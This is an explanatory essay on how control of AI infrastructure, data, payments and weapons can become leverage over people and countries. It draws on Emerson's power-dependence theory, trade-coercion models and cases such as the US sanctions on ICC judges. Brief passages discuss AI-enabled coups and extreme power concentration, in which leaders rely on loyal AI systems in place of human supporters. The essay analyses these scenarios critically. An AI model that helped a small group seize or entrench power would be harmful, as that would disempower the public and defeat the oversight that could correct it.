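# How control of AI, data, digital money and weapons could become power over populations

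## What does it mean for dependence to become power?

People and governments increasingly rely on a few suppliers for artificial intelligence (AI), data systems, payments and automated weapons. This reliance becomes power when a supplier, or a government that can give the supplier orders, can withhold something that others need and cannot easily replace. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. She lost her credit cards and her Amazon and Google accounts, according to The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026). One government could cut her off from all of these services because the firms that provide them must obey US law or fear the consequences of defying it.

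### Power as the other side's dependence

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will even when others resist. A payment company that handles millions of purchases a day is useful to its customers, but it has power over them in Weber's sense only to the extent that it could get them to accept something they would rather refuse.

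Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, traced this ability to dependence. He objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" as if power were a trait like height. The same person may dominate one neighbour and obey another, so the statement that somebody has power is empty until it specifies over whom. In Emerson's scheme the power of A over B is the amount of resistance in B that A could potentially overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

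P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A as B places more value on goals that A can help or hinder, and less as those goals become easier to reach without A. Emerson claimed only these two directions and left the exact relationship to be measured. In one of his examples, a home builder needs a loan. The lender's power grows as the builder wants the house more, and shrinks as other lenders offer the money.

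Emerson counted the difficulty of switching to an alternative as part of dependence. Residents of the Netherlands use the DigiD login to reach the tax authorities, health care providers and pension funds, and it runs on the servers of a company called Solvinity. In May 2026 a judge refused a request to end the Solvinity contract because a responsible move to another supplier would take six to eight months, according to Techzine's *The Netherlands blocks Kyndryl's acquisition of Solvinity*. If the government suddenly lost the service, a replacement that took that long would be of little help.

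The *outside option* of a person, firm or country is the best it can do after refusing a demand and losing access. *Leverage* is the ability to get someone to comply by threatening to withhold or do something that matters to them. It is strong when the threatened loss is large and their outside option is poor. Dependence usually runs both ways, so Emerson wrote a matching equation for B's power over A and called the difference between the two powers A's "power advantage". *Counterleverage* is the leverage that the dependent side holds over the side it depends on. A supplier with a hundred million customers depends on them as a group but hardly at all on any one of them, so threatening to leave gives a single customer little leverage. Emerson also described four ways the weaker side can restore balance, including developing other sources of what it needs.

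On this account, power can exist without being used, and it becomes visible only when A makes a demand that B dislikes. It can also extend beyond the area where the dependence arose. Emerson observed that someone who depends on another for love and respect may let that person draw him into crime. The sanctions on the judges similarly used dependence in one area to apply pressure in another. Washington sanctioned Prost's French colleague Nicolas Guillou because he had authorised an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and the sanctions affected his payment cards, online bookings and parcel deliveries, as Corlin (2026) recounts in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare*. Guillou found the loss worst where a service had no European alternative, which fits Emerson's second variable, the availability of alternatives.

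### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

Emerson's equation applies to any pair of actors, from playmates to nations, but it does not explain why so many people come to depend on the same few suppliers. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) attribute this to the structure of economic networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to join the services that most others already use, because a service with many users is more useful to each of them. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that carry most of the traffic, and leaving a hub is hard unless others leave too.

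Dependence can become power without anyone planning it. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own system for messages between banks. European banks and its American competitors worried about depending on a rival's product, so they set up a cooperative, SWIFT, which sent its first message in 1977. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it that year. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and they had come to depend on it.

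Farrell and Newman distinguish two things that a state can do with a hub:

- It can deny or penalise access. They call this the *chokepoint effect*. A *chokepoint* is an input or connection that very few suppliers control and that users cannot easily replace.
- It can watch what passes through. They call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could see everyone else.

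To achieve either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies fit for the purpose. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States, acting with its allies, could both watch users of financial messaging and cut them off. They judged that it could also use the internet for surveillance, but lacked the domestic institutions to have other states removed from the network. That judgement concerned whole states, but sanctions law can also reach individual users of internet services, as the case of Prost's Google account shows.

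Earlier theorists of interdependence would expect these advantages to fade. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that networks have several possible hubs, that vulnerability tends to be mutual and that gaps in a network fill in over time. Farrell and Newman reply that finance and the internet became more centralised as they grew, and that a challenger has to persuade many users to move together. They accept that networks may change in the long run, and that their argument doesn't cover goods with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. Which side is right therefore depends, in each case, on whether another channel exists. Bartha (2026), in *Hosting is not capturing*, gives the simplest form of this test, which is that a foreign controller has a chokepoint if a critical resource reaches a country only through the channel it controls, and nobody has one if the country can get the resource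 through several independent channels. Extra channels cost money, which is one reason countries do without them.

Farrell and Newman wrote about states. The definition in Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) covers any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, so it includes companies. A company that owns a hub doesn't need jurisdiction over it, since it can close accounts or change its terms directly, as far as the law allows.

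The pressure often reaches people indirectly, through institutions they depend on. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, describes how a European bank that US sanctions do not directly bind may still close a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its American business. The customer depends on the bank, and the bank depends on access to the United States, so Washington can put pressure on the customer without having any dealings with them.

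### Four means of control and their possible holders

*AI infrastructure* comprises the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and network links on which AI services run. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concentration at each layer of the supply chain and found that it rises upstream, from the models towards the inputs they need. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. This makes users less dependent on the developer, but they still need chips. AI infrastructure also brings *algorithmic interpretation*, which is automated scoring, sorting or summarising that determines what a person, a record or an event counts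 as, such as whether a bank transfer counts as fraud.

Data is the means of control closest to the panopticon effect. Whoever holds records of people's movements, messages, purchases and dealings with the state can find the person who matters and learn what that person would least want to lose.

Whoever controls payments can stop a purchase or freeze savings. Digital money adds new forms of this control. A *central bank digital currency* (CBDC) is a direct claim on a central bank, and a *retail* CBDC is one for the general public. A *stablecoin* is a token that a private company issues and aims to keep at a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Either could become *programmable money*, whose issuer builds in limits on where, when or for what people can spend it.

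Weapons give power through the threat of harm, while AI, data and digital money mostly give it through the threat of cutting off access. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey them. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, proposes that military AI systems should require several independent authorisations before any extreme action.

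A company, the dependent people's own government or a foreign government may control any of these means. Who controls them mostly affects what the dependent people can do about it. Customers can sue a company, or switch to another supplier if one exists. A home government commands courts and police, but in a democracy people can vote it out. People under pressure from a foreign government can't vote there, often have no standing in its courts, and may have to rely on their own government to bargain for them. In the judges' case, a foreign government exercised power through services owned by private companies.

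### Concentration and the failure of correction

*Power concentration* is the gathering of economic, political, military or informational power in one actor or a small group. Writers differ widely on how much concentration is cause for concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that asked 272 experts to rank AI risks, describes the risk broadly as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, with inequality growing. Much of that description could also fit an ordinary profitable monopoly.

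Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case far more narrowly, with three conditions that must all hold. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power, whether through sole access to the best models, control of chips and data centres, or a combination of AI with something else, such as a security service. Second, that actor or group must use the power to disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

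The judges' case falls well short of this. The sanctions hit a small number of people and needed no AI, and opponents are contesting them. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) reports that the organisation and three others asked a US federal court in August 2026 to strike down the sanctions regime. The case is good evidence of a chokepoint in use, but very weak evidence for a future in which a majority permanently lose control.

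*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this objection in general form, arguing that concentration and dependence do not by themselves establish a catastrophe. People may still have decision rights, other suppliers to turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would fail. A long delay before recovery would not prove that recovery had become impossible.

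The objection does not undermine Stead and Hobbs's definition, which already includes entrenchment as a condition, but it does weaken arguments that infer the loss of a civilisation from market share. Stead and Hobbs do offer reasons why correction might fail. A leader with loyal AI systems would no longer need the generals and officials who could remove him, and people whose labour and military service had lost their value would have less to withhold. *Artificial Intelligence* adds an older argument from economics, that a firm that dominates its market can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to do so, since that influence helps protect its dominance. This last mechanism has the longest record. The others depend on AI replacing people to a degree that it has not reached, and Hadshar, who thinks the danger is serious, acknowledges in *Extreme power concentration* that power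 is still substantially distributed today.

Dependence can do serious harm long before it becomes permanent. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most problematic where the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change providers or obtain a review. These are ordinary forms of correction, and one can already check whether a given service allows them, without predicting the long-term future.

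### Three grades of evidence

Claims about these powers come in three grades, and conspiracy stories usually rely on presenting one grade as another. *Documented use* means that a record shows somebody exercising the control against somebody else. *Existing but unused power* means that the holder already has the legal authority or technical access but has not exercised it. A *forecast* concerns a power that would first need new technology, new law or a change of ownership. Social scientists have long distinguished having power from using it. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that Weber meant by power the capacity, while the political scientist Robert Dahl meant the actual use.

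Prost's closed accounts are a documented case of the United States using dependence to make a judge's life hard, but they don't show that it can change her rulings. Leverage also requires the target to give way, and Prost and her colleague Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza vowed that the sanctions would not affect the court's work, The Guardian reported.

On 9 October 2026 the US government went further and sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The US Treasury then issued licences that allow certain transactions for the court's telecommunications, software and pensions, according to Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The government has the authority to block those transactions but has chosen for now not to use it fully. Laws, contracts and technical permissions can prove that such a power exists, but not that anyone intends to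 use it.

The DigiD dispute belongs with the forecasts because the sale that would have given an American owner control of the servers has not taken place. When the American company Kyndryl tried to buy Solvinity, privacy experts and politicians feared that US authorities could obtain the data of more than 16 million users or even have the service switched off (Cybernews, *Dutch government delivers final blow to Kyndryl’s Solvinity acquisition*). Sanctions on the judges made that fear reasonable. The Dutch government prohibited the sale in May 2026 and later upheld the ban, which Solvinity's majority shareholder has since challenged in court (The Hague Insider, *Dutch government faces new legal challenge over blocked US takeover*, 2026).

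### Refusing a system and losing access to it

A *non-adopter* is a person, community or country that chooses not to use a system. Someone whom others shut out is *excluded*. The two can look alike, since neither has the card or the account, but they differ in how much they depend on the provider, which in Emerson's equation determines the provider's power over them. The non-adopter has decided that the service isn't worth using on the terms offered, or gets the same thing another way, so the threat of withdrawal has much less force. Prost was excluded, and she wanted her cards as much after the sanctions as before.

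How freely people can refuse a service is a matter of degree. IamExpat's *US takeover of DigiD operator too high a risk* cites a survey, without naming its source, in which 87 percent of people in the Netherlands said they would stop using DigiD if the American takeover of its operator went through. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only a stated intention, and respondents risked nothing by stating it. Residents use the DigiD login for taxes, pensions, health insurance and social security, and many government services are nearly impossible to reach without it. Someone who chose to give it up on principle might soon find herself shut out of her pension.

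## How much leverage does a dominant supplier gain?

Emerson's equation relates power to dependence but doesn't measure either. Economists have tried to measure them in trade between countries, beginning with Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. According to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its economy between the wars to gain leverage over its neighbours. He argued that both sides gain from voluntary trade, but not necessarily equally, and that the side that would lose less if trade stopped can use that difference as leverage.

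Hirschman advised small countries not to let any single great power take too large a share of their trade, and he designed an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. Economists now call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and mostly use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Because the index is calculated from existing trade, it doesn't show what a country could do if a partner stopped trading with it. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, point out that Hirschman himself thought a country's dependence was determined by how well it could find substitutes. He and most of his successors nevertheless used existing trade to measure dependence.

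### The most a supplier can demand

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) includes the search for substitutes in its model. One country, the hegemon, controls goods and services that foreign firms use. First, every government sets policies for its own firms, such as a subsidy for a domestic payment system. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it demand for money, a change in what the firm buys or a political concession, and threatens to cut off any firm that refuses. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

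A firm accepts if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing:

V − T ≥ V°

Here V is what the business is worth with access, T is the cost of the demand, and V° is what the business is worth after a refusal (its outside option). The largest T the hegemon can impose is therefore V − V°. Suppose a bank earns 100 million dollars a year with access to dollar payments and 70 million without it. The bank will give up as much as 30 million a year to keep its access. If a domestic payment system would let it earn 90 million without dollars, the limit falls to 10 million, even though dollar payments are as useful to the bank as before.

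The hegemon wants a wide gap between what a firm earns using its services and what the firm could earn after refusing its demands, which is the firm's outside option. It can widen this gap by improving its services or making the alternatives worse. A firm that faces the hardest possible bargain gives up the whole gap and keeps only its outside option, so a government that wants to protect its firms tries to improve that option. In the model, a hegemon may also gain leverage by subsidising its exports, so that foreign customers buy them and never build up industries of their own. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this could be a reason for China to keep its manufactured exports cheap.

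### Why the alternatives stay poor

A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join it, so small systems are poor substitutes for a large one. Clayton and colleagues mainly argue that the same economies of scale create both the benefits of a shared system and the leverage of whoever controls it. In their model, the hegemon gets foreign banks to use its service more, and their domestic one less, than would be best for the world as a whole, because each bank that leaves the domestic system makes it worse for the others. The economists expect information technology and AI to work similarly, but only finance stands out in their estimates.

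Firms can unintentionally help weaken their own alternatives. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of a small European country whose firms use network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The United States threatens to stop selling American goods to any firm that keeps using it. Each firm considers only its own cost of switching, but every firm that gives in makes Huawei's technology a little less attractive to the rest, so the next firm is easier to persuade. The country's government would take this harm to other firms into account, so it would be harder to persuade than the individual firms.

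### Several threats at once

A supplier of many things can threaten to withhold all of them if a customer refuses a single demand. China's Belt and Road Initiative offers developing countries packages of loans, infrastructure projects and access to manufactured goods. A government that defaults on the loan risks losing everything else in the package, and Clayton and colleagues argue that this bundling gives Beijing more room to ask for political concessions. The bundle can also help the borrower, because a lender can trust a borrower that has more to lose and may offer it a deal that it would otherwise refuse. The lender can then demand part of that benefit.

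Joint threats also let a hegemon apply pressure in one industry to get something from another. Suppose a country's phone companies buy from Huawei and its carmakers do not, and US export controls would ruin the carmakers but barely hurt the phone companies. Threatening the phone companies would achieve little, but Washington could threaten the government with the loss of the car industry unless it makes the phone companies change supplier. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the hegemon prefers this route when it has little leverage over the firms whose behaviour it most wants to change. It prefers to press firms directly when a technology's value to each firm depends heavily on others using it, because it can then exploit each firm's disregard for how its choice affects the rest.

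A hegemon can also get other suppliers to join in cutting off a customer. If the United States stops only its own banks from serving that customer, the customer may turn to banks in London or Frankfurt. If those banks refuse too, it has very few alternatives left. The next calculation shows why the last few suppliers matter so much.

### From 80 to 99 percent of the supply

Treat all the foreign suppliers of an input, such as financial services, as one bundle. When suppliers that account for a share ω of the spending on that bundle withdraw, its price rises by the factor

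(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. Each supplier is nearly indispensable when σ is only slightly above 1, and suppliers are almost interchangeable when it is high. The price of the bundle is the cost of getting the same benefit from it as before. In this calculation, that price rises even though no remaining supplier raises its charges, because the buyer has to make do with fewer and less suitable services.

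Clayton and colleagues use σ = 1.78 for finance, a weighted average of published estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. For all other goods and services they use σ = 6. The formula then gives these price factors:

| Share of foreign supply withdrawn | Finance (σ = 1.78) | Other goods and services (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |
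| 99% | 366 | 2.5 |

Raising a supplier's share of foreign finance from 95 to 99 percent makes the price factor almost eight times as large. For goods, the same step adds much less, because the remaining suppliers can replace most of what the others provided. The finance column is sensitive to σ, which economists find hard to estimate. With σ = 3, the factor at 95 percent would be about 4.5 instead of 47. Clayton and colleagues observe that American financial leverage would shrink quickly if σ were actually 3 or more.

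A bundle that costs 47 times as much need not ruin a country. Its firms can turn to domestic suppliers, and they may have spent little on the foreign bundle in the first place. The paper's formula for the total loss includes both. For a single sector it is

loss = β/(1 − β) × s × 1/(1 − ς) × ln(1 − f + f × (1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1)))

where s is the sector's share of all spending on inputs and f is the part of that spending that goes abroad. A second elasticity, ς, measures how easily domestic suppliers replace foreign ones, and the authors set it at half of σ. The parameter β, which they set at 0.8, governs how output grows as a firm uses more inputs. The result is a loss of profits in log points, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small.

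In 2019 the average country spent about 5 percent of its input budget on finance, and 17 percent of that went abroad. With those averages, the loss is about 26 log points if the hegemon controls 99 percent of foreign finance, 16 at 95 percent, 11 at 90 percent and 9 at 85 percent. Leverage still grows faster as control nears 100 percent, but much less sharply than in the table. At 95 percent control, Clayton and colleagues' own formula implies that firms in the average country would refuse any demand that cost them more than about a seventh of their profits. This tempers their claim, made for a general audience, that a country facing that level of control must accept whatever terms the hegemon demands.

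### What the United States and China could threaten

To estimate leverage between real countries, Clayton and colleagues combined records of trade in goods and services with tables of what each country's industries buy at home and abroad. They used data for 2019, before the pandemic disrupted trade. They calculated how much a country would lose if the hegemon alone withheld its supplies, and how much if the hegemon's allies did so too. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada and several other countries. The Chinese coalition adds Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran. Including allies changes China's figures much less than America's. The table gives the estimated loss of profits in log points.

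| Target | United States alone | American coalition | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 | 37.2 | 4.9 |
| Singapore | 6.2 | 34.0 | 7.8 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| India | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Finance explains much of the jump from the second column to the third. By withholding financial services, the United States alone could impose a loss of 4.6 log points on firms in the Emirates, while the coalition could impose a loss of 26.6. The coalition often supplies more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's foreign finance, so few other sellers remain. China's leverage comes almost entirely from goods. Finance accounts for less than 0.1 of the 6.8 points China could make Vietnam lose.

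These figures estimate what a complete cut-off would cost, so they describe power that exists but has not been used. They count only profits, because the model holds wages and other domestic earnings fixed. If profits make up a fifth of national income, as they can in the paper's set-up, Mexico's 13.8 log points correspond to less than 3 percent of its income. However, the main estimates use broad categories of goods, so they miss narrower chokepoints. China sells a modest share of the world's goods overall but may control most of the supply of certain rare earths.

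Bhattathiripad and Veetil instead measure a country's capacity to harm another more than itself by ending their trade. They simulated 3,160 breaks in trade, one for every pair among eighty economies, and compared the two countries' losses. In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as much as the other, relative to its size. The losses were close to equal in only one pair in seven. The United States had the advantage over all seventy-nine of its partners, and China had it over all but the United States. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 percent or less.

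Much of this asymmetry comes from differences in economic size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The balance of trade explains almost none of it. The United States buys far more from China than it sells there, yet it still has the advantage in the simulation.

### How much a small alternative is worth

If leverage falls steeply once control is incomplete, a country can protect itself without matching the dominant supplier. Clayton and colleagues argue that a small or medium-sized economy could withstand much of the American coalition's pressure if another provider held 10 percent of the market. A provider that small would have little leverage of its own, so the country would not become equally dependent on it. Managers follow the same logic when they keep at least one supplier outside China, a rule known as "China + 1".

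Clayton and colleagues use Russia as their main example. After its 2014 invasion of Crimea brought a first round of Western sanctions, Russia developed SPFS, a domestic system for messages between banks, and further developed its domestic payment system, years before foreign card networks left the country in 2022. It also connected to Chinese systems. According to one set of trade estimates, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 percent to about 84 percent. In the price formula, this cuts the factor from about 30 to about 10. Russia also began spending a smaller share of its financial budget abroad. Given both changes, Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved.

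They suggest that this helps explain why the 2022 sanctions hurt less than many expected. The data are too weak to settle the matter. Another international dataset shows the coalition's share declining only slightly over the same years, and Russia's own reports eventually show it falling to zero, probably because reporting stopped. Russia and China also have an interest in hiding payments that help Russia evade sanctions. In the paper's appendix, the authors call the evidence "not conclusive", but their magazine article leaves out that reservation and presents the fall in power as a fact.

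A small alternative supplier also has to be able to take on new customers. Clayton and colleagues assume that a country that the hegemon cuts off can buy more from the remaining suppliers at unchanged prices. That is reasonable for one small country with time to adjust. Bhattathiripad and Veetil look at the short run, when suppliers cannot sell more than before and have to ration their customers. If the hegemon cut off many countries at once, a supplier with a tenth of the market could not serve them all immediately. A backup supplier gives the most protection if it has spare capacity and customers already know how to use what it sells.

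### Cost, belief and overuse

The gap V − V° is the most a hegemon can obtain, and several things can keep it from getting that much. One is the loss it would suffer by carrying out its threat. In the model, the hegemon loses nothing by cutting off one tiny firm, since the rest of the market carries on as before, but cutting off a large customer means losing that customer's business. Canada would suffer far more than the United States from a complete break, but even a 1 percent fall in American economic activity would be a large loss to accept in order to punish an ally.

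The target must also believe the threat. The model assumes that a firm that refuses will lose access, but a real government may suspect a bluff or prefer the loss to the humiliation of giving in. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a dispute in which the defending country's political advantage depends on how strong the norm of resisting coercion is. In that model, a limited target for strategic supplies can prevent coercion without a general retreat from trade.

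Full compliance is rare in practice. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) notes the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that one should judge economic pressure against what would have happened without it, because the target almost never does everything the sender wants. The record of sanctions can also mislead because the hegemon never has to carry out a threat that works, and nobody may hear of it. Clayton and colleagues looked for such cases by using language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports. Western firms mostly reported that they had complied with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. The controls on semiconductors also gave Chinese firms a reason to build alternatives, and they responded by spending more on their own research.

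The main danger for a hegemon that uses its leverage too often is that other countries will leave its system. In the simplest version of the theory, every other country does best to ban the hegemon's financial service. The hegemon would take all the benefit of using it, and any use would weaken the domestic system that the country needs to fall back on. The hegemon then has no customers left to threaten. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme result of a simple model, but they expect a milder version in reality. Each country that leaves makes the shared system less useful to the rest, which gives them more reason to leave. Everyone can end up poorer than if no country had tried to coerce another.

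A hegemon can avoid this by promising to take less. In the model, it commits to taking only a small, fixed fraction of what its customers' business is worth with access to its services. Other countries then keep using those services, and both sides do better than if they separated completely. The promise works only if the hegemon cannot easily break it. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as sources of rules that limit powerful states and so make it safer for others to depend on them. They think Washington and Beijing have both become less committed to such rules, and that many countries are building defences as a result.

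### When the target is one person

A person, like a bank, has an outside option, and life without access can be much worse than life with it. A payment company loses almost nothing by closing one person's account, so that person has good reason to believe a threat to do so. Joint threats also apply to individuals, because a person can lose several services at once, as Kimberly Prost did.

The formula for market shares fits individuals badly. A country can buy a tenth of its financial services elsewhere and move more business there in a crisis. A person may have only one or two bank accounts, and if both banks fear the US Treasury, switching between them doesn't help. Washington then effectively controls all of her supply (ω = 1), which makes the price factor infinite. The model's measure of loss also fits individuals badly. A firm that loses a seventh of its profits remains in business, but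 someone who cannot receive her salary may be unable to pay the rent.

She also cannot protect herself by building an alternative before the threat arrives, as countries do in the model. Even firms rely on their governments for that, because a payment system with one user is worthless. People face the same problem as the firms that drop Huawei one by one. Each person considers her own convenience when she pays by card, but each payment gives the shop slightly more reason to drop cash.

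A hegemon may treat a country gently to keep it in the system, but it has no such reason to spare one person unless others see how that person was treated and prepare to leave too. A government can also respond on behalf of millions of people, as the Dutch government could by blocking the sale of DigiD's operator, which no single user could have done.

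## Who can cut off access to AI infrastructure?

A bank that uses AI to review loan applications may buy the service from a software company, which pays a developer such as OpenAI to use its model. The developer runs the model in a data centre, on chips that the American company Nvidia designed and a Taiwanese factory made with Dutch machines. The bank can lose the service if there is trouble with any of these suppliers, although it has a contract only with the software company.

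### Concentration from machines to models

*Artificial Intelligence* compares these layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table gives market shares for 2025, except for models, where it gives usage in July 2026.

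| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators (the main AI chips) | one firm, 86% | at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | one firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud services | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
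| Models, by usage on one platform | one firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

The paper gives no index for accelerators, so the figure here is a minimum calculated from the leader's share alone.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. The Dutch government requires a licence to export them and, under American pressure, has never allowed one to be exported to China. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and its customer TSMC could also remotely disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded, though nobody has used this power. Developing a replacement for the machines takes many years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

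Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Nvidia can decide which customers to supply first, and the US government can forbid a sale by refusing an export licence. According to a 2021 source, 92 percent of the most advanced chip production was in Taiwan. That figure is still often repeated, but it predates the opening of TSMC's plant in Arizona, which took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production. Google has reduced its dependence on Nvidia by designing its own chips, and it held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Like Nvidia, however, Google relies on TSMC to make its chips.

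Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A rival data centre would also need electricity. In the United States, a typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. Local opposition delays some projects further.

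Most customers rent computing from a cloud company instead. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26 percent of this market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61 percent, down from 63 percent a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). With the new shares, the index falls from 1,410 to 1,293. Part of the change comes from AI developers that now sell computing themselves. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI among the ten largest providers. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes by disabling its subscriptions, while moving to another provider can take months, as in the case of the DigiD login.

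Models are the easiest layer to replace. A developer can revoke the digital key that gives a customer's software access to a model, but a programmer can often switch simple software to another model in a day. Customers have a wider choice of firms than of countries. The concentration index, measured by the nationality of the organisations that produce leading models, rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026 because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that competing models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, in which case switching models would not protect a customer if access to that cloud or chip were cut off.

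Applications such as email and office software have no comparable index. They are often harder to replace than models because an organisation keeps its records in them and has trained its staff to use them.

AI infrastructure also needs a network connection. Elon Musk's company SpaceX operates well over half of all working satellites through its internet service, Starlink. It can refuse service to a single terminal or switch off coverage over a whole area. The European Union is planning its own satellite network, IRIS², for around 2030.

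### Six cases and who made the decision

Cutting off access gives leverage only if it comes with a demand the target could meet, and few documented cases fit that description neatly.

US sanctions can cut off access to technology services. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed a sanctions order against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in response to the arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

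Microsoft's account of how Khan lost access has changed. The company told Danish media of a process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's access, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct this evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to a summary by The Register in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

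The pressure to disable the email account came from Washington, whoever disabled it. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) reports that Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to twenty years in prison or a fine of a million dollars. It also reports that the sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office in the first months but did not stop its investigations. Email was among the easier services to replace. The court also stores and analyses evidence in software from an American company, Relativity, under a five-year contract signed in 2022.

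Under the October 2026 sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court (ICC), US businesses and banks must stop dealing with the court if it does not address American "concerns" within 180 days, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). A licence lets American companies go on providing email, web hosting and video calls until April 2027. Peter Harrell, a scholar of economic law at Georgetown University, reads the licence as an attempt to avoid giving Europeans another reason to leave American suppliers. If he is right, the court benefits from the leverage Europe has as a much larger market for those suppliers.

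Sanctions imposed abroad can lead a provider to cut off a company's digital services at home. Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025. Microsoft, an American company, then cut off Nayara's email and other services in India, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Nayara called this a "unilateral interpretation" of European law and went to the Delhi High Court. According to Rediff (2025), the services stopped on a Monday and came back that Wednesday, shortly before the hearing. The court closed the case but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

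Nayara scaled back operations at its refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara lost its email only briefly and had a legal remedy that Khan lacked, because Microsoft does business in India and an Indian court could give it orders.

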